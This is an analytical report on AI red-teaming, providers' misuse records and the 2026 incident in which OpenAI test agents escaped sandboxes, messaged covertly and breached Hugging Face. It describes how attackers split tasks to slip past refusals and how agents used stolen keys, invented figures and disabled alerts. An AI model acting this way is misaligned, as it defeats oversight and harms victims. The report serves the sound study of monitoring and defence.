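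Models differed widely in their resistance to prompt injection in Gray Swan's latest public tests. Within 15 attempts, the tests compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (December 2026). An earlier Gemini model was the weakest in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The two tests differ too much to measure Google's improvement, but a company's results for one generation of models are a poor guide to its results for the next.

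### What the testers may see, and what they may publish

The three groups of testers work under very different conditions. The table describes typical arrangements in the tests above and in OpenAI's programme for outside experts.

| | Experts recruited by the company | Government teams | Crowds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anything from an unfinished model to the released product, as the company decides | Can include prototypes, models without refusals and the monitor's reasoning | A web interface to models whose names are hidden, mostly with imitation tools |
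| Time | A campaign, often before a launch | Up to several months, in repeated rounds | Three weeks to a month |
| Incentive | The company's pay or invitation | A public mandate, but also a need for the company's cooperation | Prizes and rankings |
| Publication | The company chooses what to release | Own reports, sometimes without naming products | The organiser publishes success rates but few working attacks |

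Recruited experts can recognise whether an answer would actually help someone in a laboratory, which a crowd could not. VentureBeat reported that before the launch of ChatGPT Agent, 16 researchers with relevant doctorates submitted 110 attacks on its biological safeguards, far fewer than a competition would attract, and 16 of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. The company has a lot of control over such a test. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI's own staff generally make the first decisions about which subjects to test, although the outside experts can then broaden or refine the list.

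Government teams had the deepest access. OpenAI let the British institute disable individual safeguards and read the reasoning of its monitoring models, which helped the testers find which layer had failed. Such access makes a test more thorough but less like a real attack, so testers need to report it along with the hours they spent. A government test also may not cover the released product. In December 2026, the institute found that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, but it tested a version without the public product's safeguards against cyberattacks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

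Crowds supply a variety of attacks but are paid very little. The 2025 competition offered $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 for each successful attack. Some of the prizes rewarded the number or speed of successes, which encourages people to reuse attacks that work. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* (2026) profiles a security engineer who took part in more than 1,000 of Gray Swan's challenges and earned $10,000 in nearly a year, an amount few professionals would give up paid work for.

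A company's bug bounty lets outsiders attack the real product and pays them for reporting flaws, but its rules determine what they look for. OpenAI's public safety bounty covers hijacked agents and ways around account bans but excludes ordinary jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in occasional private campaigns (Help Net Security, *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, 2026). A hijacking must work at least half the time to qualify, so CAISI's attack, at about 50%, would have been a borderline case. An attack that works 10% of the time would not qualify, although a fraudster who tried it in ten documents would have a 65% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

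None of the three groups publishes everything. The British institute did not name the systems whose jailbreak times it compared, so customers cannot use the result to choose a product. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and gave the full collection to the British and American government institutes. They published only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. Withholding the rest is sensible security practice, but it prevents other researchers from checking most of the successes. A language model judged whether an agent's answer had concealed the attack, and the researchers had not tuned its pass mark on the competition's data.

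Financial ties also complicate independence. Gray Swan (2026) states that it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control over them, unlike the private tests it conducts for AI companies. But its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models it ranks, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan developed 12 of its benchmarks with Nvidia, then published the result that ranked an Nvidia model last for prompt injection. This is some evidence of independence, but it cannot rule out subtler influence.

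Government institutes have no products to sell, but they depend on the companies for access to models, and their resources differ greatly. The British institute has about 100 employees and £360 million in public money, while the American CAISI will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In April, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. By September, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (October 2026) mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Britain's AI minister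 said in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon, but its agreements with the companies remain voluntary.

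## What providers' records of misuse show

AI companies also publish reports about people who have misused their products. These reports are the main public evidence on whether banning a few heavy abusers prevents much of the harm.

The most detailed report is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It describes about 40 operations that the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation (another developer training its own model on Claude's answers without permission).

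In these cases, a few people operated on a large scale. One subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. A Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human, and at least 25,000 people talked to the personas in two weeks. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and writes that they "aren't typical misuse", so they can't show what share of all harmful requests comes from people operating on this scale.

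OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably in China, that produced social media posts about American data centres and tariffs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws partly on misuse of Google's own model, Gemini, and partly on break-ins that its subsidiary Mandiant investigates for the victims. Investigating break-ins can reveal attackers whom no AI company's monitoring has noticed. Google also reports the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believes somebody developed with AI, and says it may have prevented a large attack by discovering the exploit first.

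Most of the crimes in providers' records are familiar. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, and says the people behind them "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster".

### How companies find abusers, and how late

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists automated detection, the enforcement team, partners and public information as sources of leads. The company found most of the cases in its September report through its own detection or investigations, but some needed outside help. A group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner tipped it off about a propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI supplied the lead to a fake grassroots campaign in Kenya. WhatsApp supplied the lead to the Cambodian fraud network in OpenAI's *Disrupting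 a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

Outside tips could help estimate how much misuse a company misses. Suppose outsiders reported 20 operations and the company had already caught 15 of them by itself. Its recall would be about 75%, at least for the kind of operation that outsiders notice. The reports mention tips that led to a new case but don't count tips about accounts the company had already banned, so outsiders can't do this calculation.

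The companies seldom state how long an operation ran before they found it. OpenAI's June report gives neither the original lead nor the duration for its two Chinese groups. In other cases the dates give a rough idea:

- A hacktivist attacking European political parties worked for a month on stolen API keys, the passwords that let software use a model.
- A researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.
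- A French advertising agency's network of fake news sites was already publishing on 11 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers only operations that it disrupted from December onwards, so the ban came at least 11 weeks later.
- An Iranian operation that used ChatGPT placed nearly 100 articles in real media outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

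Anthropic writes that it stopped the French network early, before it could build a real audience. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles, but hardly anyone was reading them.

A delay of weeks matters more for theft than for propaganda that nobody reads. Hackers whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group took about three hours to get from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud accounts.

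### A blocked request and the platform behind it

Anthropic describes one case from detection to the aftermath of the bans. In May 2026, its biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, spread more easily and evade immunity better. Such work can help develop vaccines, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. The company kept investigating after the request was blocked because the application described the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute.

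The investigation led to a platform that gave access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform disguised their location and sent their requests through a service that keeps no records of content. It also sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse.

The classifier could only have stopped individual requests. The investigators found the business behind those requests by looking at accounts and infrastructure. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and informed governments and other AI companies.

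The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the platform's developers were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities and had improved the rerouting so that biological questions went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude edited the results.

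A simple calculation shows why a quick return matters. If an operator works for *T* days before each ban and needs *d* days to come back, the bans remove

d ÷ (T + d)

of the operator's working time. With 30 days of undetected work and three days to return, that is about 9%. The calculation leaves out the cost of new identities and the chance that an operator gives up, and later bans may come sooner because the company knows what to look for. Still, banning an account and stopping its owner are clearly different achievements.

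Filters had a more lasting effect on the bird flu researcher. They blocked the work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, which have weaker safeguards but are also less capable. Anthropic estimates that these models mainly provided clerical help. The company is assessing its own product, but its estimate fits what these older models could do.

### The espionage campaign of November 2025

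The best-known case of misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 under the name GTG-1002. The attackers, whom the company suspected of working for a state, split a large hacking task into innocent-looking pieces and gave them to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The model had little reason to refuse any single piece, but someone reviewing the accounts could see that the pieces belonged to one task. Anthropic then banned the accounts and notified victims.

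According to AI CERTs, which sells professional certificates in AI, Anthropic found that the agent had executed up to 90% of the tactical steps. AI CERTs adds that some researchers urge caution because independent validation is limited. Counting steps also ignores how much each one matters. If an agent runs 990 routine scans and commands while a person makes ten decisions about whom to attack and what to steal, the agent has done 99% of the steps, but the person may still have done the part that made the attack work. Anthropic partly concedes this point in its later report, which notes that people kept control of the choice of targets and that a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

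The later report has better evidence of what refusals miss. An Iranian developer used free accounts, spread over 16 one-person organisations, to build spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently once the developer split the job into ordinary-looking web development tasks and continued it in smaller, later sessions. This agrees with the experiments on split tasks, but here the attacker had a real purpose.

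Several other cases follow the same pattern. A procurement manager in Moscow made routine requests for price quotes, supplier searches and tender documents to get around European trade controls. The instructions for the dating personas read like those of any companion chatbot, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. In Yemen, engineers developing guided rockets spread the work over many sessions and hid what the software was for. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but let others through. The engineers test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong.

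Account review did not always stop misuse that the model failed to refuse. A Chinese security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents, and the model complied over many sessions without any intervention. The report is more credible because Anthropic is disclosing its own failure.

Attackers continued to use methods like GTG-1002's after it was exposed. By September 2026, Anthropic had found similar methods among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and anyone can download software that reproduces much of GTG-1002's setup.

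### When the account belongs to somebody else

User monitoring depends on the provider being able to infer something about a person from the account they use, but attackers increasingly steal other people's access. The hacktivist's software searched public files for API keys and rotated between them, mixing malicious requests with those of the keys' owners. The ShinyHunters hackers used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

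If a thief stole the API key that the insurer's assistant uses to reach its model, the model's developer would see unusual requests from a customer it knows well. Banning the account would leave three thousand employees without their assistant, and the thief would switch to another stolen key. The developer would do better to replace the key and warn the customer, but it would first have to notice a few hostile requests among thousands of ordinary ones.

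Services that promise to keep no records protect confidential work, but they also leave investigators nothing to read after misuse. After its biological cases, Anthropic concluded that providers need to retain some data and check who their users are. Anthropic has an interest in being allowed to keep such records, but the chikungunya case does support its conclusion.

### Eleven million bans

The threat reports cover a few dozen operations, whereas Anthropic bans millions of accounts. Anthropic publishes its overall ban figures in *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), but does not give the reasons for the bans. No AI Lockout, a campaign for better appeals, reproduces the figures for late 2025. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

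| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, the period missing from the table, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025).

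The 11.4 million bans do not represent 11.4 million abusers stopped. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* page lists account creation from an unsupported location and breaches of the terms of service among the reasons for a ban, so a student who signs up from an unsupported country for homework help may be counted. One person can also account for many bans. One producer of fake news in Bangladesh used 29 accounts, and Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of the largest distillation campaign it has measured, used thousands. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week for this kind of copying alone.

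The overturned bans are more informative, because in these cases the company changed its own decision. The 0.37% for early 2026 looks reassuringly small, but it is closer to a minimum for the share of bans that were wrong. A wrongful ban enters the figure only if the user appeals and the reviewer agrees:

wrongful bans = bans overturned ÷ (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of those who win).

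If one in five wrongly banned users appealed and 70% of them won, the 42,000 overturned bans would imply 300,000 wrongful ones, or 2.6% of all bans. The appeal and success rates here are invented because the real ones are unknown, but many people probably open a new account or change provider instead of appealing. Users also have to log in to reach the appeal form, which excludes anyone who can no longer log in.

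The success rate of appeals, 10.6%, is probably higher than the share of all bans that were wrong, because people who believe they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than the owner of a thousand fake accounts. A company may also restore an account as a second chance, even if the ban was correct.

Between late 2025 and early 2026, bans rose nearly eightfold and overturned bans rose about 25-fold, while the share of banned users who appealed stayed at about 3.5%. Reviewers may have become more lenient, but it is at least as likely that a larger share of the banned users were innocent.

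None of these figures gives the false-alarm rate among innocent users, because calculating it requires the total number of innocent users. They also contain no information about abusers whom monitoring missed.

### The misuse found and the misuse tested

Published safety tests and providers' records both cover biological weapons, hacking and fraud. But none of Anthropic's seven areas covers toxic language or the misrepresentation of social groups, the subjects of many of the evaluations that Rauh and colleagues counted.

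The bigger difference is that the requests in AdvBench are openly harmful, while the people in the threat reports mostly wanted help with engineering, translation or office work. At the radio station in the Central African Republic, the operator had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the president and to Russia, and then score staff articles to help decide whom to dismiss. In the distillation campaigns, many of the requests were ordinary programming and reasoning tasks. A judge reading such answers one at a time would mark most of them as safe.

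This supports the roadmap's recommendation to test whole tasks in their setting. A realistic test of surveillance might measure whether an agent will build a database of petitioners over 20 sessions, and whether the provider notices.

The threat reports also describe a real prompt injection attack of the kind that product tests try to prevent. A Russian-speaking criminal planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing environment, which then leaked the vendor's API keys for several models. The criminal tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but did not reach it.

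Threat reports cover people with hostile aims. A user whom a chatbot harms by accident breaks no rule and would never appear in them, so the lack of such cases is no reason for red teams to stop testing for bias or for bad advice to a suicidal user.

### Cases that never reach a report

Companies choose which cases to publish, and some choices serve their interests. OpenAI's June report concerns propaganda against American data centres and OpenAI itself. Anthropic accuses its competitors in its distillation cases. The accusations may well be correct, but outsiders can't examine the account data behind them.

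Independent evidence exists for some cases. Microsoft described the same hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to Russian spies. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories reported on a surveillance product that closely resembles one that Anthropic found being developed with Claude. This evidence makes it less likely that the companies are inventing or greatly exaggerating the operations, but it doesn't show how representative those operations are.

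Detection methods also affect which misuse providers record. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material. In 84% of them, software had matched an uploaded file to one already known to be illegal, and in 13% a classifier had recognised new material. Known files may be that common, or they may be easier to find. Influence operations could also appear more often in the records because they leave public posts that researchers can trace, whereas successful blackmail does not.

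In one less selective search, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states. It found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science and a few with notable potential for harm. A search like this shows how much innocent work there is alongside the alarming cases, but it covers only users the company could connect to those institutions.

The effect of bans is even harder to measure. The June report rates the two Chinese influence campaigns that OpenAI identified in the lowest of six categories of impact, because their posts stayed on one platform and attracted little engagement. Banning the accounts may have stopped the campaigns from growing, or they may have been unlikely to grow anyway. Operators' own records aren't enough to tell which, because they may exaggerate a campaign's impact. In the Russian campaign that CNA describes, which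 OpenAI placed in the second-highest category, the operators asked ChatGPT to find events they could falsely take credit for.

Banned users can also rely on other tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. The Malian platform runs on local models, so banning its developer ended Claude's help with the software but did not stop the surveillance. The Yemeni engineers had already built a simulator that works without Claude.

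No company has a control group of similar abusers whom it left alone. The nearest thing in these reports is the case of Zhipu, a Chinese developer that tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model. When Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, Zhipu's staff continued the copying with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. They switched expressly because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker.

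## What the incidents of 2026 show about monitoring agents

Suspending accounts cannot help when an AI agent does harm without a hostile user. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* (2026), about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages.

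The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum ability, so it switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products. To prevent damage, it relied on a sandbox without direct internet access. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as cheating, because they inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test questions and went to get them. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

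### Two months of warnings

The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of a service that supplied software to the sandboxes | After an alert, on-call staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that stopping it was not required |
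| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the break-in, took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
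| 19–21 July | Extended their control inside OpenAI's network | After another alert, OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source on 20 July and said so publicly the next day |

OpenAI's ordinary security tools raised two alerts before the attack. In June, the responders found the right test and had evidence that agents were using a software service to message each other and move through the network, but they let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Better detection would have helped only with the signs the company missed.

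The July repair also shows that a competent response can be too narrow. Responders treated the outage as a break-in to one piece of software, fixed that software and reported the flaw to its maker. But the agents still had the same tasks and tendency to look for a way around them, and they were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the messages between agents mattered, although another team had seen such messages in May.

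The delay may also have affected the model. The agents that set up a new message board on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had been training while the earlier board existed. OpenAI believes that the habit of cooperating began with training on a legitimate collaboration tool, and nobody has shown that the first board taught the model to build the second. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that unauthorised messages had stayed about equally common, but the share involving serious misconduct had risen sharply. A monitor that only counted these messages would have missed this increase.

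On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took full control of one of OpenAI's servers and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent analysis of the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July only. That period covers the attack but excludes the warnings in May and June and the discovery on 19 July. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the warnings it missed, but an outsider might have found more.

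### The test, the network and the people on call

The research model was part of the problem. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent than many other models and to work more closely with other agents. Both qualities are useful in an office assistant. But some tasks in this test could not be solved as intended, so a persistent agent would keep looking for another way to succeed.

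What the agents did also depended on the instructions and software around them. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task during the same kind of test. When the model ran with the instructions and software of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate in the simpler test setup. These experiments are preliminary, their results favor OpenAI's own product, and OpenAI designed them after learning what to look for. But such a large difference would be hard to explain if the fault were entirely in the model.

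The network connected agents that were supposed to be separate. If the insurer gave each of its three thousand employees a private copy of the assistant but let every copy write to the same folder, a test of one copy would never reveal that the copies could pass information to each other. At OpenAI, the shared service had a legitimate purpose, and many agents used the same login for it, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others.

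OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the evaluations where the incident began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news article. The company's customers had more protection than its research network, even though the network contained the more capable model and the tests encouraged hacking.

This goes beyond the case that Wang and colleagues made in the roadmap, which concerns systems built around products. The main model in this incident was never part of a product, so a red team could have tested ChatGPT and Codex thoroughly, against good specifications, and still missed the danger. An AI company's own test network also needs a specification, and a threat model in which the attackers are agents that the company itself started. In July, hundreds of these attackers were inside the network from the beginning and shared what they learned.

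### From cheap screening to a person

OpenAI first tightened its containment in August by restricting sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

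OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes several layers of monitoring. The layer that takes the least compute uses probes, like those Anthropic and Google use against misuse by customers, to find suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Another model reviews the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reads more of the record and reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a further automated step compares that account with other records, such as network logs, before deciding whether to alert a person, who can then investigate and stop the job.

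The later layers require more resources per case, so they examine fewer cases. Anthropic's misuse filters save resources in the same way, but they check for forbidden content, whereas these monitors check whether an agent exceeds its instructions, deceives someone or manipulates a test. An agent can do any of these with text that contains nothing objectionable.

Reading the agent's reasoning helps, as it did in the earlier example of the agent that copied a user's pictures. But it also tempts developers to punish a model in training whenever a monitor flags its reasoning. The model may then learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while still doing the same thing. In its October account, OpenAI treats avoiding this effect as a separate problem.

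The monitoring uses a lot of compute. Constantin (2026) reported the overhead in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* in August, two months before OpenAI described the layers. If a 20% overhead applied to all of a company's research and the supply of computers stayed fixed, the company could do about 17% less research. Anthropic's early filters had a similar overhead, and the company later found a design that needed much less compute. OpenAI may find a more efficient design too, but extending the monitors to more agents increases the total compute they use.

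OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) describes how monitoring fits with alignment training, sandboxes, and safeguards that block dangerous actions. The company contains models in sandboxes during research, monitors them closely once its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse for outside customers. OpenAI says it no longer relies on sandboxing alone, and it has good reason, since agents got out of their sandboxes in both July and September.

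### A replay and a live catch

OpenAI ran its new monitors on the recorded behaviour from July to find out whether they would have made a difference. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to interrupt the agents.

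In the September case, a model reached the internet during training from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October.

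The replay is much weaker evidence than the September catch. By the time OpenAI published the result, it had studied the incident for three months and knew what the agents had done, which records mattered and where its earlier monitoring had gaps. A monitor that its developers improved after an incident ought to detect that incident, just as a filter ought to block the jailbreaks in its own training data. Detecting an escape that looks different would be a harder test.

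A replay also cannot show how the agents would have behaved after the alert, or whether the first intervention would have been enough, because the recorded actions cannot change in response to one. In July, for example, closing one route to the internet led the agents to another.

The biggest uncertainty is how people would have responded to the warning. It would have saved Hugging Face only if someone had understood it and stopped the tests. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders received a correct alert about the same kind of test and decided that it could continue. They would probably decide differently now, but a replay without responders cannot show that.

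Even if the replay had been a fair test, a single test shows little about how often the monitor catches escapes. A monitor that catches only one escape in 20 has a 5% chance of catching a given escape, so one success rules out, with 95% confidence, only catch rates below 5%. The replay also doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, and an alert 30 minutes after the escape is less useful if the same system raised a thousand others that day. According to Diario TI, OpenAI made the reconstruction itself and nobody has published an independent validation.

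In September, by contrast, the monitor had to find the escape among ordinary work, and a person had to respond without knowing the answer in advance. Both did so quickly, though the times are still OpenAI's own figures. The case came to light because the monitor worked. OpenAI could not have reported an escape that nobody noticed, so one catch is not enough to estimate what share of escapes it catches. The sandbox had also failed, and the model had already reached the internet when the alert came, so the monitors limited what could happen next but did not prevent the escape.

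### When the clock starts

The two figures of 30 in the replay are not straightforward. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, about 76 hours before Hugging Face's servers first disclosed internal data to them. An alert 30 minutes after the agents reached the internet would have come three days before the breach, so the replay probably counts from a later escape. Counting from the first unauthorised internet access in May would make the warning more than six weeks late.

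These starting points are all valid, but they measure different things. A company that reports its time to alert should name the event that starts the clock, because otherwise it can choose whichever event makes the monitor look fastest. It should also report the delay between an alert and an action that stops the agent. In September, OpenAI took at most 18 minutes to get a person looking at the case. In July, more than five hours passed between the last alert and the first attempt to stop the tests.

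According to the August report, OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something concerning. If the teams on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that OpenAI introduced in November for its research network. It blocks further output from a job within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction to stop.

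Under this plan, nearly all of the delay comes from detection and human judgement. An automatic stop would be faster, but every false alarm would halt somebody's work. With 1,000 jobs a day and false alarms on 1% of them, a company would interrupt ten harmless jobs daily. That might be too many for routine programming. In a hacking test with the usual safeguards off, losing a few runs would matter little, so it would make sense to stop first and investigate afterwards.

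### Coverage as well as recall

The roadmap's measures for a monitor, recall and precision, leave out activity that the monitor never receives. For an agent that starts to do harm, the chance of stopping it in time is roughly

coverage × P(alert in time, if monitored) × P(people act in time, after an alert),

where coverage is the share of relevant activity that the monitors examine. In the July tests, coverage by the misalignment monitors was zero. Their recall could have been perfect without changing anything.

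METR, an outside group, checked Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses and estimated that the monitoring could cover only 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, published in October. OpenAI reports that it has fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research have not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

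By this estimate, the share of traffic that the monitors don't cover could be 6% or 25%. If the other two factors in the formula were 90% each, the company would stop 76% of harmful agents with 94% coverage and 61% with 75% coverage. This assumes that agents are equally likely to misbehave in monitored and unmonitored work, which was not true in July. A company could monitor 94% of its traffic and still have all of its hacking tests in the remaining 6%. Coverage is more informative when a company reports it separately for each kind of work, starting with the work that could do the most damage.

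The review assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, so the percentages do not describe the expanded system. According to The Tribune, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, all internal use of Codex, and most work by a broader group of less capable models. This includes the tests that went wrong. It still leaves an unknown share of the less capable models' work unmonitored, and outsiders have not measured the new coverage.

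Red teams could measure all three factors together. For example, they could place a harmless imitation of an escape in a real training run without warning the people on call. They would then record whether an alert comes, how long a person takes to respond and whether the run stops. Such a drill would have tested the decision that failed on 27 June. It would need careful limits, because it interrupts people who may have a real emergency to handle.

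### Smaller cases and missing rates

ITPro reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar problems with their own agents after the Hugging Face case. In September, OpenAI introduced a procedure for publishing such cases, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and released six reports. In one case, a model that could not find some earnings figures used other people's exposed API keys without permission, then invented the figures and presented them as real. In another, OpenAI found 27 instances of a model altering the summaries it used to continue its own work.

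These cases widen the range of behaviour that a monitor has to recognise, but they don't show how common that behaviour is. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's warning that the reports describe individual instances and should not be taken as a measure of frequency. Twenty-seven altered summaries would be much more alarming in a hundred runs than in ten million.

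OpenAI also describes an agent that disabled security alerts because a user had asked it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent had applied the instruction to monitoring notifications as well. This weakened oversight even though nobody wanted to avoid it. Monitoring therefore needs to work even if the agent misunderstands an ordinary request, and alerts should not depend on the agent's cooperation.

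The company acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that findings from its own researchers' work may not apply elsewhere. The insurer's agents would do different tasks, with different permissions and fewer people watching. If an alert arrived there at six in the evening and nobody read it until nine the next morning, the delay would be 15 hours. According to Metz and Stone, the agents that acted against Hugging Face did much of that work in 13 hours.
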